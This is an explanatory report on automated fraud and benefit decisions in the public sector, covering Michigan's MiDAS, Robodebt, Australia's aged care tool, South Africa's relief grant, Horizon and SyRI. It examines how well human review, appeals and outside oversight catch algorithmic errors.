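People often say that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. That figure comes from the first batch of automated cases the agency re-examined. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the counts, 20,965 findings overturned out of 22,427. The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

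| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The fair comparison with 44% is therefore 85%, not 93%. Even that doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. Investigators may have received cases with better evidence. The table also leaves out 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal.

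It is also uncertain whether a person decided every case in the second group. Agency witnesses told the federal court that examiners had decided the claim of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. But the key steps in the log were marked "batch", meaning that the software had taken them. These steps happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency said that in most reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. These people should have been flagged for overpayment without being penalized for fraud.

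The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a different main reason for reversals, based on an interim count of the cases staff had worked on. In 72% of the reversals in that count, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this method, so the agency dropped the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some of the people it cleared may have been dishonest, but the agency never had the evidence to prove it.

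Investigators probably caught some of the software's mistakes, since the choice of cases alone is unlikely to fully explain a gap of 41 percentage points. But human review is not a working safeguard if the agency still has to withdraw 44% of the fraud findings that people reviewed.

### The lawsuits

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and the state later banned fraud findings based only on a computer-identified discrepancy. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a federal settlement that made other reforms binding. The agency had to obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks, and to wait for the result of any appeal before collecting.

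The agency's review led to refunds of $20.8 million. WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases to refund $21M* adds that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

Compensation took much longer. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It considered the information he had sent only later, then declared its findings void and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people in his position could sue the state for damages. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

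Cahoo's federal case went less well. In 2023, an appeals court ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. In the ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the judges held that no earlier case had clearly made the notices unlawful, because the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance to appeal before the state took anything. The judges did not decide whether the notices were lawful.

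### Why a second look can add nothing

Michigan's staff used the same decision rules as the software, and those rules required a finding of fraud if a claimant had not replied. Robodebt's manual step had the same defect. Dutch officials reviewing childcare benefit claims could not see why the model had selected a family.

Michigan's staff also came under pressure to agree with the software. CSG, a consultancy that advised the agency, wanted it to change a "culture where staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". CSG proposed that MiDAS recommend a result and an examiner check it. If the examiner disagreed, a manager would have to approve the change, so it would take more people to drop an accusation than to confirm one.

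Reviewers also have their own reasons to confirm a flag. An examiner who clears a fraudster may have the mistake traced to them in an audit. If they confirm a wrongful flag, nobody will notice unless the claimant contests it, and few do. Appeals resolved only about 7% of Michigan's fraud cases from those two years.

Lack of time makes this worse, since agreeing with a recommendation is nearly always quicker than checking whether it is true. Yet proper review may cost less than agencies fear. Michigan made about 67,700 fraud findings in 22 months, or roughly 150 each working day. If an investigator needs two hours to call the claimant, get weekly wages from the employer and write down reasons, the state would need about 40 investigators. At $100,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year, which is small compared with the penalties the state was collecting.

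### What experiments have found

Even a reviewer with time may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In a related problem called selective adherence, reviewers follow the output when it fits what they already believe about a group.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe three experiments in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). People were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that officials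 had become more alert to discrimination.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. Worse, he wrote, the policies give false reassurance and let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for a bad system. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of review works before they adopt the algorithm. European legislators nevertheless require human oversight for some AI systems.

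The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large test of whether such oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

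About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not protect the applicants. Professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They tended to choose women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair model, and discriminated against women with the generic one. The fair model did not remove their nationality bias.

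Yet the professionals often rejected the models' advice. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. But their rejections did not correct for the model's bias, so it still shifted the overall result.

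EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, says that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for quick choices on a screen. It is weaker evidence about fraud investigations, because participants saw only the facts the model had used and could not call anyone or ask for a document. In interviews afterwards, some asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

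### When reviewers do catch mistakes

Reviewers do better when they know something the software doesn't. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child abuse hotline where staff saw a risk score for each family when deciding whether to order an investigation. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had also heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, so they had other grounds for doubting a score.

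In HMRC's pilot, staff could check payroll records as well as the travel data. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals in the interim count happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. HIIG, a German research institute, found in a study of lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases.

The job of nominated officers at British banks is to decide which suspicions are worth reporting, and they pass on only a minority of the internal reports they receive. They usually have the customer's payment history to rely on too.

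### Australia's aged care tool

Australia has recently tried the opposite approach with its Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines how much government-funded care older people can get at home. A trained person meets each applicant but cannot change the result. The tool does not look for fraud, but the same question arises about what a human in the process can do.

An assessor interviews the applicant at home and enters information about mobility, memory, daily living and other circumstances into a tool. According to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*, the tool scores the answers and applies fixed rules to set the level of funding. Since the Support at Home programme began on 1 November 2025, assessors have not been able to override the funding level or the person's priority for care.

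An official still formally makes the decision. According to an internal email in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), "assessment delegates" set the level but must follow methods laid down in the rules. If the rules leave a delegate no choice, the tool is the adjudicator. At a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was.

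A reasonable argument for the ban is that it can make assessments more consistent. Two assessors may judge the same person differently, and an assessor may be more generous to people who are articulate or have a pushy relative. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also found that people's own preferences affect how they use an algorithm's advice. But consistency is only valuable if the tool is reasonably accurate, and the government had little evidence that it was. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 measures, each with its own errors, and that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the services people need. Aged Care Guide reports that the government never trialled the algorithm before the rollout and did not consult care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

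Assessors had expected to keep it, according to HelloCare (2026). Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of the group's intent.

The department received 989 requests for review under the new system, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June 2026 it had closed 606 of them:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
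| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Other or not stated | 65 |

When the department either confirmed or changed a decision on review, it changed it 59% of the time. People with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review, so the tool's overall error rate is probably much lower. But an assessor visiting the applicant at home might have corrected these mistakes the same day.

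In July the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the government voted against it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, instead promised human oversight of contested decisions. On 26 October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's concern that assessors could not change a result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate.

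The government expects to start a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. This will help some people, but a frail applicant may not know that a result is unusual or have the energy to dispute it. According to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), a Senate committee went further in its interim report in late November, calling for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the tool. The committee also found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care.

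### What a reviewer needs

To be useful, a reviewer needs enough time to investigate each case, and an agency should work out how much before it decides how many flags to raise. If its staff can properly examine 50 cases a day, it should not give them 500. It can raise the threshold for flagging or let the remaining claims continue without penalty until someone is free to review them.

The reviewer also needs evidence other than the data that produced the flag. For a mismatch in income, that means payslips or weekly payroll figures. For a missed flight, it could be a letter from a school. The claimant is often the best source, provided the agency explains what it suspects before asking.

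Reviewers must be able to reverse a result in practice as well as under the rules, so dropping an accusation should take no more signatures than confirming it. Because overrides can bring in a reviewer's own prejudices, the agency should record the reasons for them and compare how often each group of claimants benefits. That seems a better way to deal with inconsistent assessors than Australia's ban on overrides.

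Finally, the agency has to measure how often reviewers reverse a flag and compare the result with the precision of the flags. Suppose only 25 of every 100 flags are right, as in the earlier example of a million benefit claims, and reviewers reverse 10. At most 25 of the 90 flags they confirm can be right, so at least 65 honest people face a penalty that a human has approved.

A low reversal rate could also mean that the flags are accurate. To find out, the agency can mix in cases it already knows to be legitimate, without telling reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers uphold the flags on most of those too, the agency should stop imposing penalties based on their approval.

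## How a flagged person can contest the decision

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to have a wrong decision examined and reversed. A claimant may have the payslip or lease that a reviewer needs, but it can help her only if she knows what the agency suspects and someone has the power to act on the evidence.

Recourse, unlike contesting a decision, means finding out what to change to get a better decision next time. If a bank refuses someone a loan and tells her that she would have qualified with £5,000 more income, she can look for a better-paid job. But if the bank had her income wrong, she needs it to correct its records. Recourse seldom helps much in fraud enforcement. For example, a mother whom HMRC wrongly believes to have emigrated already lives in Britain, so she can't fix the error by changing where she lives.

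Freiesleben and colleagues argue that research on explaining AI decisions has concentrated on recourse and neglected contestability. Their framework holds an agency to its own standards, which it can fail by penalising either someone who did nothing wrong or someone whose true data did not reach its threshold. An agency can make the first error without the second. If it acts only on claims with at least a 90% probability of fraud, up to one in ten of the people it penalises will be honest even when it follows its rule perfectly, and each of them still has a good case for being cleared.

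### Why an explanation may not be enough

Suppose Nadia, a single mother, claims a housing benefit. A model gives her a risk score of 0.70, and the agency suspends payments to anyone who scores above 0.60. The model's inputs include the number of adults registered at her address and how long she has lived there. The agency tells her that it would not have flagged her if she had lived there for six months instead of five. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change in the data that would have changed the result.

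Nadia might reply that a month can't make anyone a fraudster, so the model should treat the two cases alike. Even if she is right, she has shown only that the model is wrong about one of them. Its mistake might be failing to flag the imaginary claimant with six months at the address.

Other common methods have the same weakness. LIME estimates whether each piece of data raises or lowers the score in cases like Nadia's. If it showed that a longer record of accurate reporting raised her score, the model's probabilities would be wrong somewhere near her case, but correcting them might only lower her score from 0.70 to 0.68. Anchors finds a set of facts that almost guarantees the result, such as two registered adults and a recent move. If those facts apply to people whom the agency has good reason to trust, the model is wrong about some of them, though not necessarily about Nadia.

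Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of these results mathematically. In each case the claimant can show at most that the model contains an error somewhere near her own data. Most models contain such errors, so an agency can admit one and still reasonably keep its decision.

### Three grounds for reversal

The simplest ground for contesting a flag is wrong data. Nadia's file shows two adults because the previous tenant never told the council that he had left. With one adult, her score falls to 0.35, and the agency has to clear her under its own rule, because it could refuse only by questioning the model it relied on. If the corrected score were 0.65, fixing the mistake would not change the result. To find out whether a correction would clear her, Nadia has to see the data the agency used and have some way to rerun the model with the right figures.

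Now suppose the record is correct. Nadia's brother is registered at her address so that he can collect his post there, but he rents a flat in another city. The model has no input for his lease. The agency's suspicion was reasonable given its data, but the lease is strong evidence against it. Freiesleben and colleagues call such evidence overruling evidence. They show that, for a decision-maker who uses evidence perfectly, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the agency has no formula for how much a lease should lower the score, so Nadia has to persuade a person.

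The third ground is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many choices that hardly affect a model's overall accuracy, such as the random number that starts the training. Suppose the agency trains 100 versions that differ only in such choices, and 60 flag Nadia while 40 do not. Whatever the right decision is on her data, at least 40 of the versions are wrong about her. If the agency had no good reason to prefer the version it used, it had at least a 40% chance of picking one that was wrong about her.

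That figure describes what her data justify, not a 40% chance that she is innocent. Even if all 100 models flagged her, that would not prove her guilt, because models that learned from the same biased investigations can all make the same mistake. Disagreement between models is the weakest of the three grounds. It shows that her suspension depended partly on luck, which is a strong reason to restore her payments, but the agency could still fairly ask who lives at her address. It also cannot be used to contest fixed rules such as Robodebt's, which had no rival versions to compare.

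A person who appeals on any of these three grounds accepts the agency's rules. The grounds would have helped the woman in the Robodebt example, who needed her employer's dates, but not a Dutch parent who had paid €50 too little towards her childcare. That parent needed a court willing to rule that the penalty was disproportionate.

### How much a claimant should have to show

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and they ask only for the second. A single counterfactual can meet that standard. If Nadia learns that the model would not have flagged her had she been born in the country, she can demand a review even if other facts also raised her score.

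That particular counterfactual is hard for her to get, because many are true of any decision and an agency can pick a harmless one. Checking them all soon becomes impractical, because two characteristics may matter only in combination. Three characteristics that should be irrelevant, each with one alternative value, give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker to help them choose. For clerical mistakes, they recommend showing the person her record and asking if it is right.

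Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, would let people run up to 50 such tests after an adverse decision. If altering something that should not matter, such as a name, changed the result a lot, the organisation would have to justify the difference. Freiesleben and colleagues would count such a change only as a sign of an error nearby. Stewart also expects people to run the tests without a lawyer, but Huang and Grote doubt that most would know what to ask. Their doubt seems justified, given the Dutch parents who could not find out what was wrong with their claims.

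The disagreement about evidence shrinks if a review requires less evidence than a reversal. If Nadia's score changes when only her surname is changed, that should be enough for an official to review her case. Whether it should also restore her payments depends on who has the burden of proof. If the agency has to prove fraud, a score that depends on her surname is not sufficient proof.

Stewart also examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had obtained some evidence of how the system worked or had treated people, and in one of the 11 resolved cases where they had not. In four cases the organisation gave a detailed explanation but no such evidence, and all four challenges failed.

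Stewart accepts that these figures do not prove that access wins cases. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and challengers with strong cases may be more likely to get access. One researcher classified all the cases and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. That rule probably put some strong cases in the successful group almost by definition.

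### What a working appeal needs

An appeal can fail before anyone considers the evidence if the notice doesn't reach the person or doesn't give a usable reason. Michigan often sent notices to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to open. Nadia can't act on "Your claim is under review", but she would know whom to ring if the notice said "council records show a second adult at your address since March".

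She then needs the file, including where each record came from, because if she corrects the agency's copy but not the council's, the next data match may flag her again. The time limit should start when she receives the file. Suppose she has 30 days from the date on the letter. If the letter takes four days to arrive and the file takes another ten, she has only 16 days left to find a lease and get advice. Some people will also need an adviser, an interpreter or a telephone line answered by a person.

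Nadia may not be able to afford an appeal if her payments stop while she waits. At £150 a week, a 20-week wait would cost her £3,000. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended welfare payments, because a recipient might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because people did not have to be poor to receive them. If Nadia's payments continue and she loses, she may owe another £3,000, so the agency should tell her this and let her choose whether to keep receiving them.

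Finally, the person deciding the appeal must be able to look beyond the data that produced the flag. The rules for South Africa's relief grant forbid this.

### South Africa's relief grant

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 and now pays R370 (rand) a month, about $23, to working-age adults with almost no income. The income limit is R624 a month. The social security agency checked applicants against government databases and asked banks how much money had gone into applicants' accounts. Any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money received for someone else, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). If a woman with no money of her own received R700 from her sister to buy medicine for their mother, she would be R76 over the limit.

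*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) sets out the appeal rules. A rejected applicant could appeal to a tribunal only online and within 90 days. She could submit only what she had already given the agency, and the original online form had no place for extra documents. The woman in the example could therefore never show anyone her sister's message. The rules excluded all overruling evidence and made it very hard to prove that data was wrong.

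In January 2025 Twala, a High Court judge in Pretoria, declared the database and bank checks invalid. The judge ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices and defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments. The judge also deleted the word "not" from the rule that applicants "may not" submit new evidence on appeal, so that the rule allowed it. The state had already conceded that its appeal process was too narrow.

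The National Treasury argued that a grant on this scale needs strong protection against fraud, and that no other method proves a person's income as reliably as bank data. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but found that the state was using these to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The Treasury has a point, because a system that relied only on people's own declarations would be easy to abuse. But its claim that a wider appeal would correct any mistakes is doubtful, given how many there may have been. The groups that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, partly because the unemployment data were more than a year old. If only a tenth of those 4.5 million appealed, the tribunal would have 450,000 cases.

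GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reports that Twala let the state appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness". At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled three months later. About 8 million people receive the grant.

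The campaigners told the appeal judges that the database checks had a 33% error rate and that the tribunal rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Both figures are the campaigners' own, and no court has confirmed them. The 99% rejection rate could mean that the original decisions were nearly always right, but it could equally mean that the tribunal looked at the same bank deposit and reached the same answer.

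### Why few complaints prove little

Michigan's records are strong evidence that a low number of complaints doesn't mean an agency's decisions are sound. Appeals resolved few of the state's fraud cases, and the agency later withdrew about 44,000 findings that no appeal had corrected. Yet agencies often treat a low number of complaints as a sign of sound decisions, as HMRC did during the Child Benefit checks.

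The number of successful appeals depends on both how many decisions are wrong and how many people appeal. Suppose two agencies each flag 1,000 people. The first is wrong about 100 of them, and half of those 100 appeal and win. The second is wrong about 500, but its forms are so difficult that only a tenth of those 500 people appeal and win. Both agencies record 50 successful appeals.

Success rates on appeal, such as those in Australia's aged care reviews, probably overstate how often the original decisions were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An agency can get a much better estimate by having a reviewer reopen a random sample of uncontested decisions, contact each person and accept new evidence.

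Flagged people also have a better chance when they contest decisions together. Pi and colleagues found that coalitions and public attention helped shape the results of the disputes they studied. A claimant who appeals alone may assume the mistake happened only to her, and perhaps only the agency can know otherwise.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

This happened to sub-postmasters, the people who ran Britain's local post offices. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster responsible. It told many who reported problems that nobody else was having them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of these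 cases.

A rule of evidence made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, anyone using a computer record as evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it was a nuisance in routine cases, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A sub-postmaster could challenge the presumption, but in practice she would have needed Horizon's error records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

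The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults was another cause, and when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the prosecutions had been an abuse of process. But the presumption meant that the Post Office seldom had to prove that its system was reliable until 555 people sued it together. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland did the same.

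The presumption remained in force after the convictions were quashed. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it, and it was still in force when that consultation closed in April. Returning to the old requirement could lead to arguments over text messages and breath tests in thousands of ordinary prosecutions. A narrower reform would make anyone who relies on a system's calculations disclose its known faults, recent changes and any complaints about similar errors. Disclosure would take little work for a reliable system, and the sub-postmasters would have learned from it that others had reported the same problem.

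Unlike a criminal court, a benefits tribunal may have no formal presumption of this kind. But a claimant is in much the same position when the agency treats a score or data match as correct until she disproves it.

### Individual rights in EU and UK law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would usually rely on the third exception, which requires the authorising law to provide its own suitable safeguards.

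The word "solely" leaves a large loophole, because an organisation can say that a person made the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling concerned credit, but by the same reasoning a fraud enforcement agency whose staff nearly always follow a risk score could be making automated decisions.

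A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

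The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation will rarely justify reversing the decision, if Freiesleben and colleagues are right. They argue that the GDPR can support much more, including a right to test the model with other data and to learn whether equally good models give different results. Stewart replies that in practice people have obtained only explanations under Article 22, and that the SCHUFA ruling did not address testing. Stewart is right about current practice, and no ruling has adopted the broader reading.

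Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened this part in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act replaces the general restriction on automated decisions with permission to make them under safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. These rights apply only if no human had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The definition matters because Michigan's investigators and the Dutch officials would both have counted as formally involved.

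### Whether explanations help fraudsters

Agencies that resist disclosure usually argue, as Sweden's Social Insurance Agency did, that it would teach fraudsters to avoid detection. They are sometimes right. If claimants knew that HMRC's match looked only for absences of at least 12 weeks, someone living abroad could avoid being flagged by flying back after 11. Huang and Grote add that people with more education and money are better placed to exploit such knowledge, so disclosure could make a system less fair.

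The risk of helping dishonest claimants depends on what the agency discloses. Telling Nadia that the council has two adults registered at her address helps her a great deal if the record is wrong, but it helps a dishonest claimant much less, because he already knows who lives with him. He could forge a lease, but the agency can ring the landlord. Details that are easy to change and have little to do with entitlement, such as the time of day someone applied, are riskier to reveal. They are also poor grounds for stopping anyone's payments, so an agency that keeps them secret should use them only to choose which claims to check.

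Letting people test the model is riskier than showing them their own data. Stewart's limit of 50 tests would probably stop one person from working out how a model behaves, but a gang with 100 flagged accounts could run 5,000 tests. Stewart recognises this risk and proposes that only licensed representatives should run the tests in fraud detection. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should mediate when the two sides have opposing interests. Representatives would protect the model better than open access, though someone would have to pay for enough of them. Banks need even stricter secrecy when a warning could let a customer move stolen money.

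Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 already lets a government department withhold the risk category it has given someone in a system for detecting benefit or tax fraud, but only to the extent that disclosing it would stop the system from working effectively. That may be a good reason not to tell Nadia that she scored 0.70, but it is a much weaker reason not to tell her about the second adult.

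## Who can stop a faulty system: tribunals, auditors, regulators and law

A claimant who wins an appeal gets her own money back. Other people benefit only if the agency also changes the rule that caused the error. Australia's welfare department lost appeals over income averaging for about three years but kept using the method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) counted the lawyers, the tribunal and the Ombudsman among the checks that might have ended the scheme "but did not or could not".

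### Why winning appeals did not stop Robodebt

People with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could reconsider the facts and replace the department's decision. Carney, who ruled against averaging as a tribunal member, counts about 210 first-tier rulings against the scheme. The department appealed none of them. Each ruling dealt with one person's debt, and the software carried on as before, at a rate of 20,000 letters a week.

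It suited the government to accept its losses at the first tier of the tribunal rather than appeal. Hearings there were private, and the tribunal did not publish its rulings, so later claimants could not look them up and cite them. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and a public ruling, and a defeat there would have been hard to confine to one case. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the lack of appeals "shielded" the Department of Social Services from bad publicity.

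Carney puts the share of debts that reached the tribunal at only one in 2,000, or about 400 of the 794,000. Claimants first had to complete two internal reviews, one of which the law did not require, and the department sometimes delayed the formal decision that would have given them a right to appeal. Still, 400 cases are enough to show that a method is wrong if somebody reads them.

On 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). By May the department's chief counsel had received a note of the ruling, which stated that there were no grounds for appeal, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released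 by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The note should have alarmed everyone who read it, because if the department could not contest this ruling, it could not defend thousands of identical cases either.

In early 2018 Renee Leon, the department's new head, saw another of Carney's rulings and asked, "Did we make an error?" The chief counsel replied that the department had relied on the information it had at the time. His reply treated the ruling as being about payslips missing from one file, but the tribunal had rejected the department's method.

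The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who concluded in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

### The misled Ombudsman and the draft advice

The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the scheme in January 2017 and, unlike the tribunal, could look at the whole system. On 16 January, the Ombudsman's staff met officials from Social Services. The officials knew that their own lawyers had advised in 2014 against averaging, but they did not mention it. They then asked one of those lawyers for a new opinion, and the lawyer wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that pressure had influenced this opinion and that the lawyer most likely knew it was wrong.

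When the Ombudsman's office asked in February for the legal basis of averaging, Social Services withheld the 2014 advice. The office then noticed that a ministerial briefing from the other department referred to changing the law. Social Services sent both opinions on 1 March and falsely explained that the scheme's designers had adjusted it to meet the earlier concerns.

In its report that April, the Ombudsman relied heavily on a written assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful. Both departments kept citing the report to defend the scheme, which left Robodebt better protected than before the inquiry.

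The Royal Commission blamed Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official, for misleading the Ombudsman, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared Halbert of corrupt conduct. Deception is only part of the explanation. By March the Ombudsman's office had two conflicting opinions from the same department, and the tribunal issued its ruling two days before the office circulated its draft report. Carney notes that the Royal Commission also found a culture of "keeping in with government", in which the office left strong powers unused and kept doubts about legality out of its reports.

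In July 2018 Social Services finally asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice on averaging. The draft advice, delivered on 14 August, was unfavourable. The department never had it finalised, so officials could keep treating the question as open for another year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they have not.

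### What each outside check can see and order

Powers vary by country, but these are typical:

| Check | What it can examine | What it can order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | One person's case | A new decision for that person | Rulings against Robodebt |
| Ombudsman | An agency's files across many cases | Usually nothing, only recommendations | The 2017 Robodebt inquiry |
| Audit office | A programme's plans, costs and results | Nothing, but parliament can question officials | The British Child Benefit audit |
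| Data protection authority | How a system uses personal data | Fines and an end to the processing | The Dutch tax office's fine |
| Court | The law and whatever evidence the parties bring | An end to an unlawful practice | The SyRI judgment |
| Journalists | Disclosed or leaked material and people's accounts | Nothing | The tests of Rotterdam's model |
| Class action | Documents the other side must hand over | Money for a whole group | The Robodebt settlements |

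Auditors can see almost everything inside a programme, but they usually do so after the harm is done. Data protection authorities have stronger powers but can act just as late. The Dutch authority fined the tax office two years after the office stopped using its risk model. In Sweden, the regulator closed its case once the welfare agency stopped using its model, so there was no ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

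A court can act earlier if it lets organisations sue before anyone can prove a wrongful flag. A Dutch court allowed this in the case of SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the government used in poorer neighbourhoods to search for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI could link 17 categories of personal data, including records of work, housing, debts and benefits, and produce a list of people worth investigating. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state.

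On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link records. But the state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. People the system flagged were not automatically told and could hardly defend themselves.

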